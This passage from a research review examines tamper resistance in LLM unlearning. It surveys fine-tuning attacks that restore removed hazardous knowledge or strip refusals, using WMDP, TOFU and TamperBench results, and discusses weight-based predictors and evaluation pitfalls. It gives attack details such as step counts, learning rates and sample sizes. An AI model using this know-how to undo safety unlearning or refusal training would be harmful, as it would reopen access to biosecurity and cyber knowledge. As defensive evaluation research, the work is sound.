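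Tamper resistance may also depend on whether a method uses LoRA or changes the weights directly. Che and colleagues trained ELM, circuit breaking and GradDiff as LoRA corrections, and these three had the highest scores after tampering. The other five methods changed the weights directly. The pattern is worth testing, but it doesn't establish LoRA as the cause, since RepNoise, one of those five, was only a point behind circuit breaking.

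None of the methods that preserved general ability resisted tampering well. Che and colleagues say their fine-tuning attacks last at most 16 steps, though their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50. The shortest attack, one step on 64 samples of non-hazardous biology, raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

TAR was the exception, and its resistance seems more notable than Che and colleagues consider it. They discount it because the model could barely write fluent text, but GradDiff was just as incoherent and had similar MMLU and forget scores, yet tampering restored almost all of GradDiff's lost accuracy. Poor general ability, as these tests measure it, is therefore not enough to make a model resistant. TAR's training against simulated attacks probably made the difference, even though Che and colleagues made it much shorter than in the original method,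 using 200 training steps and simulated attacks of 16 steps.

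## Weight measures that try to predict relearning

In Che and colleagues' comparison, GradDiff and TAR had similar clean scores and wrote equally incoherent text, but only TAR withstood tampering. Because the outputs didn't reveal this difference, several researchers have looked for a quantity that a developer can compute from the weights to predict tamper resistance before anyone attacks the model.

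### Image classifiers with a known right answer

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studies small image classifiers instead of language models. A developer can list the exact photographs a classifier should forget, whereas it is hard to tell which documents taught a language model about a subject. Training such a classifier takes about three hours, so a developer can easily retrain it without those photographs to get an oracle.

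Siddiqui and colleagues mainly used ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and chose 500 to forget. In one setting, these were a tenth of the aeroplanes. A classifier usually recognises a typical aeroplane even if it never trained on that photograph, so accuracy on typical images can't show whether it has forgotten them. They therefore picked the most atypical aeroplanes, and the retrained model got slightly fewer than half of them right.

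Many unlearning methods also brought accuracy on these images down to about 50%. The attack then fine-tuned each model for ten passes on the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten images. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100% for circuit breaking, random relabelling (which trains on random labels for the forget set) and SCRUB (which pushes the model's outputs on the forget set away from the original ones). The retrained model stayed at about 50%. This shows that training on the retained images doesn't teach a model the missing labels, so the other models must still have had them stored in their weights.

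A simple membership-inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether the model trained on a given image, also missed this. It was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the retrained model, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Distance and connectivity

The first weight measure is the L2 distance between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θ_u:

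‖θ_u − θ₀‖ = √( Σ_i (θ_u,i − θ₀,i)² ).

The original weights fit both the retain set and the forget set. If unlearning has changed them only slightly, a short attack may restore them. The most extreme change is to start again from random weights, as Lee and colleagues' random student does.

The second measure is linear mode connectivity. It follows the straight line between the two models,

θ(t) = (1 − t)·θ₀ + t·θ_u, with t running from 0 to 1,

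and checks whether the loss L rises on the way. The height of the barrier is

B = max_t [ L(θ(t)) − (1 − t)·L(θ₀) − t·L(θ_u) ].

If B is near zero, the models are linearly connected, and fine-tuning could follow a straight line back to the original weights without first making the model worse. A barrier doesn't guarantee resistance to relearning, because training can take a curved path around it.

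Siddiqui and colleagues compared both measures with resistance across about a dozen methods, using plots rather than a correlation coefficient. SCRUB, circuit breaking and random relabelling moved the weights only a short way, and the resulting models recovered almost completely. Two methods that penalise large weights moved them further, and their models recovered less. The lines from the original model to the retrained model and to these two more resistant models crossed a barrier, but the line to the SCRUB model did not.

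They then designed three methods to increase distance or create a barrier:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set. With 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the network a distance of about 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66.
- Weight Dist Reg lowers the retain loss while directly increasing ‖θ − θ₀‖.
- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT) lowers the retain loss at the current weights and raises the loss at the midpoint between them and the original weights.

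Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg moved the weights furthest and resisted relearning better than the earlier methods. CBFT produced a larger barrier than other methods but moved the weights only a small distance, and it resisted relearning less well. Siddiqui and colleagues concluded that distance predicted resistance better than the barrier did. However, CBFT did resist well on CIFAR-100, so the evidence against barriers as a predictor comes mostly from one dataset.

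Their figures for Weight Distortion and Catastrophic Forgetting, one of the two methods that penalise large weights, show how much resistance cost. The recovery fraction R assumes that the original model scored 100% on the forget set:

| Method | Passes of unlearning | Test accuracy, clean | Forget accuracy, clean | Forget accuracy, after attack | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 1 | 93.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | |
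| Catastrophic Forgetting | 100 | 88.2% | 41.8% | 66.1% | 0.42 |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 84.5% | 43.5% | 61.1% | 0.31 |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 86.0% | 45.8% | 58.6% | 0.24 |

Weight Distortion made the model fairly resistant to relearning after only one pass, but lowered test accuracy by about nine points. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the most resistant methods generally had the lowest test accuracy. SCRUB and the new methods are therefore not matched on test accuracy, and general damage to the model could account for some of the difference in resistance.

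The clean scores match more closely on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. After unlearning, SCRUB scored 85.8% on the test set and 85.7% on the forget set, while Weight Dist Reg scored 83.7% and 84.4%. After the relearning attack using the retain set, SCRUB's forget score rose to 93.4% and Weight Dist Reg's fell to 73.9%. But neither model had forgotten much before the attack, since the retrained model scored only 67.5% on the forget set. The forget percentages are also consistent with a test of only 77 images.

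*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a later method that repeatedly blends the current weights with randomly initialised ones, rather than adding noise once. This both shrinks the weights and adds noise, much as UNDO does in one step.

### Sharpness

Two models at the same distance from the original can still differ in how sharp the loss is around them, meaning how much it changes when the weights change slightly. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, suggest that when the loss is sharp, a few steps of fine-tuning are enough to undo the forgetting.

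Let ℓ_f be the forget loss, which is low when the model has forgotten well, and let δ be a change to the weights. The sharpness within a radius ρ is the largest rise in ℓ_f that such a change can cause:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ) − ℓ_f(θ) ≈ ρ·‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖.

The approximation treats the loss as linear over a short distance, so the worst change points along the gradient, which gives δ* = ρ·∇ℓ_f/‖∇ℓ_f‖. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which was used to train some of Xiao and colleagues' models, minimises ℓ_f(θ + δ*) + λ·ℓ_r(θ), where ℓ_r is the retain loss and λ is its weight. In each step, the developer computes the forget gradient at θ + δ* and applies it to the original θ together with the ordinary retain gradient. BECON's plateau term also reduces to ρ times the length of a gradient, so the two methods favour a similar property.

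Fan and colleagues added SAM to NPO and RMU on Zephyr-7B. The attacks fine-tuned the models on 20 to 60 samples from the forget set:

| | NPO | NPO + SAM | RMU | RMU + SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, clean | 44% | 42% | 57% | 57% |
| WMDP biosecurity, clean | 26% | 26% | 34% | 34% |
| After 20 samples, one pass | 43% | 30% | 61% | 58% |
| After 20 samples, three passes | 63% | 41% | 64% | 59% |
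| After 40 samples, one pass | 61% | 50% | 63% | 59% |
| After 60 samples, one pass | 63% | 55% | 64% | 60% |

The two NPO models have the same forget score and almost the same MMLU score. If the original model scores 64%, R after training on 20 samples is 0.45 without SAM and 0.11 with it. After 60 samples, the values are 0.97 and 0.76. SAM clearly helps against the weakest attack, the one with 20 samples, but most of the knowledge still returns after 60.

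The RMU models match even more closely before the attack, but SAM hardly improves their resistance. Fan and colleagues point out that RMU changes only three layers, while the attacker can change all of them. Letting δ cover layers 1 to 7 instead of 5 to 7 made the model more resistant, which supports this explanation. However, Wang and colleagues reported that RMU with SAM reached only 40% on the same model after one pass through 60 samples. The reason for this 20-point disagreement isn't clear, so relying on either figure alone would be unwise.

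The radius ρ was 0.01. One step of AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001 can move seven billion weights a combined distance of about 0.8, 80 times as far, so the formula gives no guarantee against a real attack. In a test of forgetting the Harry Potter books, raising ρ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered verbatim recall after an attack from 58.4 to 53.0 on a 100-point scale, but it also cut the clean score on retained knowledge from 35.5 to 23.9.

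Fan and colleagues plotted the loss around several models and found that it was flatter with SAM, and also with four other smoothing methods. All five resisted better than plain NPO. But the plots don't assign each model a number, so they can't show how well sharpness predicts recovery. Nor is the use of SAM a reliable sign of resistance, since two of Xiao and colleagues' models used it and recovered very differently. (*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies SAM to models that process images as well as text.)

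### The forget–retain alignment gap

Neither distance nor sharpness measures which weights have changed. *Distance Is Not Enough*, published in August 2026, argues that this matters more than how far they have moved. In one experiment, adding random noise to Qwen2.5-14B, an open language model, moved its weights a large distance (404) but reduced its accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions only from 58.3% to 56.2%.

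Weight distance also gives high scores to damaged models. On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO moved the weights between five and six times as far as RMU and reduced MMLU accuracy to chance. These models recovered little, but TRIAGE is meant to distinguish this kind of collapse from resistance.

The proposed replacement is the forget–retain alignment gap, or FRAG. Its reasoning starts with one layer of the network, whose i-th output is

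y_i = Σ_j W_ij·x_j,

where x_j is the activation of input channel j and W_ij is the weight that connects it to output i. By the chain rule, the gradient of the attacker's loss ℓ for that weight is

∂ℓ/∂W_ij = (∂ℓ/∂y_i)·x_j.

Suppose channel j is active on forget text but inactive on retain text. If the attacker trains only on retain text, x_j is zero, so the gradient for W_ij is zero and the weight doesn't move. Any change that unlearning made to this weight survives the attack. If a weight's channel is active on retain text, the attack can undo the change.

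To turn this into a score, the developer runs a small sample of each kind of text through the original model and records the average size of each activation, f_j on forget text and r_j on retain text. Each weight then gets two importance values:

F_ij = |W_ij|·f_j/r_j and R_ij = |W_ij|·r_j/f_j.

(A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) Let D_ij be the square of the change that unlearning made to the weight. The score is

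FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where the cosine measures how closely two patterns across all the weights agree. The score is high if unlearning changed mostly weights that matter for forget text and spared those that matter for retain text.

In a simple example, two weights each have size 1. The first has f = 4 and r = 1, and the second has f = 1 and r = 4, so F is (4, 0.25) and R is (0.25, 4). FRAG is about 0.94 if only the first weight moves by 1, about −0.94 if only the second does, and 0 if both move by 0.71. The L2 distance is 1 in all three cases.

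The derivation has limits, some of which *Distance Is Not Enough* acknowledges. It describes only the first steps of an attack, before changes in earlier layers alter the activations. It weakens when the attacker has forget text, because that text activates channels that had been silent. Few channels are completely silent, so most weights have at least a small gradient, which AdamW can turn into a full-sized step.

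### Pruning by the same rule

Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP) uses the same importance values to unlearn. Within each row of a weight matrix, it ranks the weights by F, by R and by absolute size, and combines the ranks into

S_ij = rank(F_ij) − β·rank(R_ij) + λ·rank(|W_ij|).

It then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, usually 3% of the MLP weights, and does no further training. β controls how strongly it protects retained knowledge, and λ favours weights large enough for their removal to matter.

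The main experiments use TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They measure forgetting by extraction strength (ES), which runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the model can finish an answer from a short beginning. Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters were trained to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. The main attack then fine-tuned them for one pass on the forget and retain sets together. In the smaller model, the attack raised ES by about 0.05 on average after unlearning with FRP, compared with 0.21 for NPO and 0.64 for RMU.

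FRP also lowered utility more than RMU did. In a further comparison, where FRP's utility was nearly equal to RMU's or higher, RMU's ES still rose 1.9 to 4.9 times as much as FRP's. On the Qwen model, however, FRP reduced MMLU from 78.8% to 66.8%, while cybersecurity accuracy fell only to 42.9%.

### How well FRAG predicts recovery

*Distance Is Not Enough* reports Spearman correlations between each measure and the rise in ES under the main attack. A value of −1 means that models with a higher score always recovered less. FRP chooses weights by nearly the same rule as FRAG, so its high scores are almost guaranteed, and the comparison also gives results without it:

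| Checkpoints | L2 distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|
| One billion parameters, all 15 | −0.56 | −0.92 |
| One billion, without FRP | −0.36 | −0.85 |
| Three billion, all 15 | −0.17 | −0.72 |
| Three billion, without FRP | +0.13 | −0.71 |

FRAG's reported correlations, which make it look like a much better predictor than distance, don't match the individual checkpoint scores in the appendix. With FRP excluded, those scores reproduce both distance correlations to the second decimal but give FRAG only about −0.3 at each model size. Many FRAG scores are tied after rounding, but even the most favourable way of breaking the ties gives only −0.42 and −0.36. Someone should recompute these correlations from the published code before anyone relies on them.

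Much of what remains comes from Selective Pruning, an older method that removes whole neurons. It scores far above the others on FRAG and recovers less than most of them. GradDiff, NPO and RMU are dense methods, which change nearly every weight a little, and all three score close to zero on FRAG. *Distance Is Not Enough* acknowledges that FRAG ranks such methods only coarsely. On average, FRAG ranks these three backwards at both model sizes, with RMU first and NPO last, although RMU recovered the most and NPO the least.

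The list contains several matched pairs of dense checkpoints, on which a predictor would be most useful. The FRAG values below are multiplied by 100, as in the source:

| Model and share of authors forgotten | Method | ES, clean | Utility | Rise in ES | L2 distance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One billion, 1% | GradDiff | 0.178 | 0.587 | 0.170 | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| One billion, 1% | NPO | 0.181 | 0.595 | 0.079 | 0.35 | −0.002 |
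| One billion, 5% | GradDiff | 0.108 | 0.467 | 0.354 | 0.61 | 0.003 |
| One billion, 5% | NPO | 0.101 | 0.464 | 0.237 | 0.82 | 0.003 |
| Three billion, 5% | RMU | 0.054 | 0.665 | 0.678 | 2.27 | 0.001 |
| Three billion, 5% | NPO | 0.070 | 0.662 | 0.189 | 2.02 | 0.001 |

NPO was the more resistant model in every pair. Distance correctly predicted this in the first two pairs but not in the third, where the difference in recovery was largest. FRAG predicted the wrong model in the first pair and showed no difference in the others. Each checkpoint comes from a single random seed, so the smaller gaps may be partly due to chance.

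### Changing the attack

The first-order argument applies best to an attacker who has only retain text. In the three-billion-parameter model, that attack raised ES by about the same amount for FRP (0.028 on average) and NPO (0.026), even though FRP's FRAG was more than a thousand times higher. FRP's advantage appeared when the attacker also had the forget set, where the argument is weakest. A simpler explanation for FRP's resistance may be that restoring a weight from zero takes more training than reversing a slight change.

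Further tests varied the attack on the one-billion-parameter model after it had forgotten 10% of the authors. They used new RMU and NPO checkpoints, and an oracle trained without those authors. With a learning rate of 0.00001, the RMU model's ES was 0.039 after training on the retain set, 0.038 after the forget set and 0.461 after both. For FRP, the values were 0.099, 0.090 and 0.120. Testing only one set at a time would have made RMU look more resistant than FRP. Training on the forget set alone also lasted only about 50 steps, so the amount of training may matter as well as its content. Paraphrases of the forgotten answers recovered almost nothing from either model.

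The learning rate mattered just as much. These are ES values after one pass through both sets with AdamW:

| Learning rate | Oracle | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 0.000005 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| 0.00001 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 0.00002 | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| 0.00005 | 0.135 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 |
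| 0.0001 | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |

At the lowest rate, RMU looks the strongest of the three methods. Doubling the rate makes it by far the weakest. At the highest rate, the attack damages every model's general ability, and the three look alike. Switching the optimiser from AdamW to Adagrad at that rate separates them again, with an ES of 0.597 for RMU, 0.208 for NPO and 0.137 for FRP. Plain gradient descent recovers almost nothing from any of them.

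FRP had the lowest ES of the three in every setting where the attack recovered a substantial amount from at least one method, but it only delayed recovery. After ten passes through both sets with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, ES was 0.999 for RMU, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for FRP, while the oracle reached only 0.365. FRP also started with much lower utility than the other two.

### Where the two accounts conflict

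Siddiqui and colleagues found that greater distance generally meant more resistance, and that resistant models often had a barrier between them and the original. On TOFU, distance predicted resistance only weakly, and barriers did not predict it. *Distance Is Not Enough* found no barrier for any of the 42 checkpoints made with GradDiff, NPO, RMU or FRP, even though their resistance varied widely.

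Differences in the size of the weight changes probably explain part of the conflict. Weight Distortion's noise changes a typical weight in the image classifier by about 0.02. In a language model with a billion weights, a total distance of 1 corresponds to a change of only about 0.00003 in a typical weight. The dense methods on TOFU moved the model between 0.3 and about 3, while the pruned models mostly moved more than 80, with nothing in between. So the TOFU experiments didn't test a dense method that moves a language model far from its original weights and then repairs it.

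Siddiqui and colleagues also found that rounding their classifiers' weights to fewer bits did not bring back forgotten knowledge, which fits this explanation. In language models, such rounding can bring it back, perhaps because it erases the small changes made by unlearning.

The difference between images and text can't explain everything, because UNDO moved language models far and then repaired them. When UNDO only shrinks the weights, the distance it moves them is proportional to α, and resistance rose with α. The noise test on Qwen shows that distance alone predicts resistance poorly, but it doesn't refute the idea that heavy damage followed by repair produces resistance, because it included neither a repair nor any training to forget. Some results do fail to carry over between domains. For example, TAR added no resistance in the image classifiers.

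The forgotten material also differs. An atypical photograph's label is an isolated detail that noise may easily destroy, whereas knowledge of cybersecurity overlaps with much else that a model has learned. TOFU's invented authors are more like the photographs in this respect, because the model learns about them in a short round of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment suggests that facts learned this way may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining.

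All the measures that compare weights one by one have a more basic problem, which is that they depend on the order of the hidden units. Reordering an unlearned network's hidden units, together with their connections, doesn't change the function it computes or how fast it relearns under ordinary training. But the network's L2 distance from the original may become huge, the straight line between them may cross a barrier, and its FRAG will change. These measures can therefore only be useful for comparing models that kept the original arrangement of units. They are of little use for Lee and colleagues' random student, whose units never had that arrangement.

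### Tests on other models

Siddiqui and colleagues noticed a link between distance and resistance in existing methods, then tested it by building new methods that moved the weights further. The new methods were more resistant. But they plotted distances only for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They also tested the methods on other datasets and on ResNet-34, a larger network, without showing whether distance still predicted the order of resistance. Weight Dist Reg became vulnerable on ResNet-34, which they attribute to settings carried over from the smaller network. The main test of distance and connectivity on models from outside the original study is therefore the one on TOFU, where both did poorly.

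FRAG has hardly any adjustable settings, so there was little to fit. However, *Distance Is Not Enough* compares five ways of measuring a weight's importance on the same 15 checkpoints it uses to evaluate the score, and the one FRAG uses performs best. With so few checkpoints, some of that lead could be luck.

The tests on other models are small, covering three usable methods for each of two language models on the WMDP cybersecurity questions. For Zephyr-7B, FRAG scores put the methods in the same order as their accuracy after a retain-set attack, which was 37.6% for FRP, 40.7% for Selective Pruning and 42.4% for RMU. But the attack raised accuracy by 3.2 points for FRP and lowered it by 0.7 for Selective Pruning, so FRAG predicted final accuracy better than it predicted the recovery. Selective Pruning had also forgotten little before the attack, since the original model scored 44.6%.

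Checkpoints from UNDO, TAR and Xiao et al. would be a harder test, because these models get their resistance in other ways and some already form matched pairs. An experimenter could compute distance, sharpness and FRAG for each model and record the predicted order before running the attacks.

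## Errors that create or hide a difference in resistance

Recovery scores must be valid before anyone can use them to judge a predictor. Four things can make them misleading: damage that stops a model from answering, questions that reward guessing, a poorly chosen attack, and matching averages that hide differences between models.

### Damage that looks like resistance

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Danial Ataee and Peter Triantafillou look in a model's gradients for the general damage that can pass for resistance. Their measure, CoFi (short for Concept Fisher), starts from the sensitivity of each weight θ_i on a body of text C:

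F_i(C; θ) = (1/|C|) · Σ_x (∂ℓ(x; θ)/∂θ_i)²,

where ℓ(x; θ) is the model's loss on a passage x. The sensitivity is high if a small change to the weight would change the loss a lot. CoFi compares the sensitivities of all the weights before and after unlearning:

ΔCoFi(C) = 100% · ‖F(C; θ₀) − F(C; θ_u)‖ / ‖F(C; θ₀)‖.

Suppose a network has two weights, with sensitivities of 4 and 1 before unlearning and 2 and 1 after it. The shift is 2/√17, or 49%.

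Ataee and Triantafillou compute this shift on forget text, on related text the model should still handle well, and on generic text from Wikipedia. A shift that is large only on forget text suggests a targeted change, while a large shift on generic text means unlearning disturbed the whole model. They stress that neither result proves the knowledge is gone.

They then attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning each on 50 forget documents for five passes, or about 60 steps. The table gives six of the results. General accuracy leaves out the MMLU subjects closest to the forgotten ones, and the last column averages biosecurity and cybersecurity:

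| Method | General accuracy, clean | CoFi shift, forget text | CoFi shift, generic text | Biosecurity, clean | Biosecurity, after attack | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 64.7% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 32.9% | 69.4% | 0.27 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 61.4% | 6.4% | 0.5% | 26.9% | 68.7% | 0.30 |
| NPO | 62.9% | 6.1% | 1.9% | 52.9% | 69.4% | 0.16 |
| DPO | 64.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% | 64.1% | 69.8% | 0.06 |
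| Gradient ascent | 26.8% | 4.2% | 15.3% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 24.0% | 2.8% | 11.4% | 24.7% | 27.2% | 0.00 |

(Adaptive-RMU scales RMU's target to the size of the original activations. DPO trains a model to prefer a substitute answer to the original one.)

Recovery is hard to interpret in a collapsed model, whether it is high or low. The models unlearned with gradient ascent and GradDiff recovered almost nothing, but both had collapsed. Their general accuracy was near chance, and their gradients had changed a great deal even on generic text. When Ataee and Triantafillou applied gradient ascent to Zephyr-7B, general accuracy also fell to chance, yet the attack restored 17 points of forget accuracy.

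An ordinary utility test also detects this, so CoFi isn't needed. Ataee and Triantafillou report that the two agree on generic material, and a full TRIAGE evaluation takes two or three hours per checkpoint.

They also report that the CoFi shift on forget text correlates with the rise in accuracy (Spearman coefficient 0.65), but with only 11 checkpoints, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. A bigger problem is that the rise in accuracy, unlike the recovery fraction R, depends on how much a model had forgotten. The original model scored 69.8% on biosecurity, so R is at least 0.97 for each of the first four methods in the table. DPO had hardly lowered the score, so its accuracy rose only slightly, which could be mistaken for resistance. In all eight models that had not collapsed, the attack restored the lost accuracy to within one point. None of the eight resisted the attack,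 so the correlation isn't evidence that CoFi predicts resistance. It mostly reflects larger CoFi shifts in models that had forgotten more.

Experimenters can detect collapse by measuring utility before and after the attack. To detect subtler damage, they could also fine-tune both models on a harmless subject that is new to them. If the more resistant model learns this subject more slowly too, its resistance isn't specific to the forgotten knowledge.

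### Questions that reward guessing

*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest choice is correct in 42% of the WMDP biosecurity questions. A model could therefore score 42% without knowing any biology. If unlearning had lowered its accuracy from 65% to 27%, an attack that taught it only to pick the longest choice would give an R of 0.39.

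Choices such as "All of the above" are also usually correct, and Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, tended to pick them wherever they appeared. It answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 orders of the choices. For 39 of these, it did so even without the question in the prompt.

Shortcuts, such as choosing the longest answer, may also influence how much knowledge an attack appears to recover. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* compares 21 cybersecurity questions on which an attack raised accuracy with seven on which it didn't. The correct answer was the longest in 11 of the first 21 questions (52%) and one of the other seven (14%). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

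O'Brien and colleagues used a multiple-choice test that leaves out 405 of the 1,273 biosecurity questions because results from three other models had exposed shortcuts in them. Their unfiltered model scored about 50% on the full test and 43.0% on the shorter one. Some of that drop may be because the discarded questions were easier for reasons other than the shortcuts.

Their cloze test also blocks these shortcuts, since the model isn't shown the list of choices. It averages the log probability over an answer's tokens because a total would favour short answers. If a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.5 per token and a two-token answer has 0.1 per token, their totals are −6.9 and −4.6, but their averages are −0.7 and −2.3. Averaging could favour long answers, which often contain easily predicted words. This bias doesn't seem to have helped the strongly filtered model, whose cloze score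 was near chance.

The scoring rule can determine whether an attack appears to work. Feng and colleagues scored attacked models both by the most probable answer letter and by the average probability of the answer's text. Fine-tuning restored the original model's accuracy when they scored by letter, but not when they scored by text. Fine-tuning may restore the ability to choose a letter more than it restores knowledge of the facts, but text scoring may also be less sensitive to what a model knows. Experimenters should report both scores for the attacked model and the original.

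No scoring rule can rank models whose scores are all near chance. In the TRIAGE experiment, gradient ascent and GradDiff produced different models that each answered 314 of 1,273 biosecurity questions and 528 of 1,987 cybersecurity questions correctly. Both models probably chose the same letter every time, in which case their scores only measure how often that letter is right. The Adaptive-RMU model answered 343 and 508 correctly, although it still worked well on other subjects. A reader with only these forget scores couldn't tell the working model from the broken ones, let alone judge which had lost more knowledge.

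### Attacks that make a defence look strong

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) offers a systematic way to choose an attack. The researchers ran nine types of attack on 21 models, five of which had added defences. For each combination of model and attack, search software tried 40 settings to find the one that produced the most harmful answers. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which grades answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they are.

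The search excluded any setting that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10% of its starting value, so a model that began at 45% had to stay at or above 40.5%. Without this limit, one attack on Qwen3-8B reduced its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The resulting model complied with requests but was probably of little use to an attacker.

Hossain and colleagues report each model's worst case over all nine attacks, which was a score above 0.74 for every model. The same attack was the most effective on only 14 of the 21 models, so using any single attack would have understated the weakness of some. The strength of the attack mattered even more. A tuned version of the Booster defence lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attack was limited to at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. Under the full-strength attack, every model in that comparison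 scored at least 0.82.

The limit on lost utility compares each model with its own score before the attack, so it ignores any damage from the defence itself. TAR lowered the worst-case harm score by 0.12, but its model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. A weak model gives less specific and less convincing answers, so StrongREJECT would rate it as less harmful even if it never refused. Setting the same minimum utility for every model would avoid this problem.

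*TamperBench* mainly measures refusal. Once an attack removes a model's refusals, the model can use everything it knows, but an unlearned model may no longer have the knowledge at all. The benchmark's search method can be applied to unlearning if forget accuracy replaces the harm score, but its finding that attacks succeeded against every model does not carry over.

Ataee and Triantafillou used a single attack setting and claim only that it ranks the checkpoints at that strength. The ranking can change under other settings, as it did for RMU on TOFU when the learning rate doubled. It can also change with the random seed, which is why TAR's seed fault and RepNoise's wide variation mattered.

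### The wording of harmless data

The choice of training text affects how much knowledge an unlearned model recovers, even when the text contains none of the forgotten facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) attributed much of an earlier result to the design of the test. That result, from the BLUR benchmark, was that text on a related subject brings back the most knowledge. BLUR's fine-tuning sets differed in size, and one pass through a larger set gives the model more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a fixed stopping point could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and took the best score during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared.

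They then separated subject from sentence form on TOFU. The model, Llama-2-7B, had to forget ten invented authors, and the test asked for their full names. One fine-tuning set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in much the same words as the test. They measured how similar two sentences are by

Sim(s₁, s₂) = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|),

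where d is the number of single-character edits that turn one sentence into the other and |s| is a sentence's length. The average similarity to the test was 0.23 for the set on the same authors and 0.45 for the set on different ones.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the same authors recovered none of the names, even though the training questions contained them. Fine-tuning on different authors recovered the forgotten names within a few updates. The results were similar for NPO and SCRUB.

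Yoon and colleagues think this happens because unlearning suppresses the standard opening of an answer ("The full name of the author is") more than the name itself. When they put the opening into the prompt, the unlearned model supplied the forgotten name about 90% of the time, without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on questions about other authors restores the opening, and the model then gives the name. They also unlearned the same facts using questions reworded in many ways. After 50 steps of this unlearning, fine-tuning on the similarly worded questions no longer restored the names.

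The effect may be strongest on TOFU, where many questions follow the same template. Yoon and colleagues also ran a test with Zephyr-7B, using a biochemistry review from the WMDP forget corpus. They kept its sentences but replaced the key terms with unrelated words, so a family of enzymes became a family of "stalactites". Fine-tuning on this text for 24 steps restored nearly all of the tested knowledge. However, the test had only five questions, and the altered text still named the enzyme the questions were about.

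Some comparisons of tamper resistance are unfair because the models were unlearned from text in different formats. If one developer unlearns from questions and answers and another from scientific papers, fine-tuning on harmless questions and answers might restore forgotten knowledge in the first model but not the second, merely because of the format. Attacks should therefore include text in several formats, and the methods should start from the same forget set where possible. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA recovered forgotten names faster than fine-tuning all the weights, so a fair test needs both.

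An attack can also have the opposite problem and teach the model the answers, which fine-tuning on the WMDP biosecurity corpus may do. *SHRED* (2026) describes a search of the WMDP forget corpora for long words from the correct answers. At least one such word appeared in the corpus for 92.9% of the biosecurity questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. Much of the tested cybersecurity knowledge must therefore come from elsewhere, so a model can unlearn the corpus and still answer the questions.

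### Averages that match when the models do not

Take an invented forget test with 80 questions on viruses and 20 on toxins. Guessing would get 20 and 5 of them right. The original model gets 64 and 16, and two unlearned models, M and N, go through the same attack:

| | M: viruses | M: toxins | M: total | N: viruses | N: toxins | N: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 20 | 5 | 25% | 10 | 15 | 25% |
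| After the attack | 34 | 6 | 40% | 25 | 15 | 40% |

The totals give both models an R of (40 − 25)/(80 − 25), or 0.27, which hides two differences between them. N never forgot the toxins, so anyone can get that knowledge from it without an attack. N is more resistant than M on viruses, where it ends only five answers above guessing, while M ends 14 above. N's rise from 10 to 20 on viruses may not involve knowledge, because a model that merely stopped avoiding the correct answers would gain as much.

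General tests hide differences in the same way. In the TRIAGE experiment, RMU lowered general accuracy by only one point, but the RMU model correctly answered 58 of 100 MMLU questions on computer security, while a model that another method had left almost unchanged answered 82. Small tests can also exaggerate the damage. On a set of related biology questions from two subjects, which seems to have had only 40 items, RMU scored 15 points below the nearly unchanged model. On all 310 questions from those subjects, the gap was under four points.

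Models with similar accuracy can also assign very different probabilities to their answers. NPO and RMU scored 27.6% and 25.9% on cybersecurity in the same experiment, but NPO had raised the loss per token by about 71 nats and RMU by about 9, averaged over the biosecurity and cybersecurity texts. This difference doesn't predict resistance either, since both models recovered almost completely.

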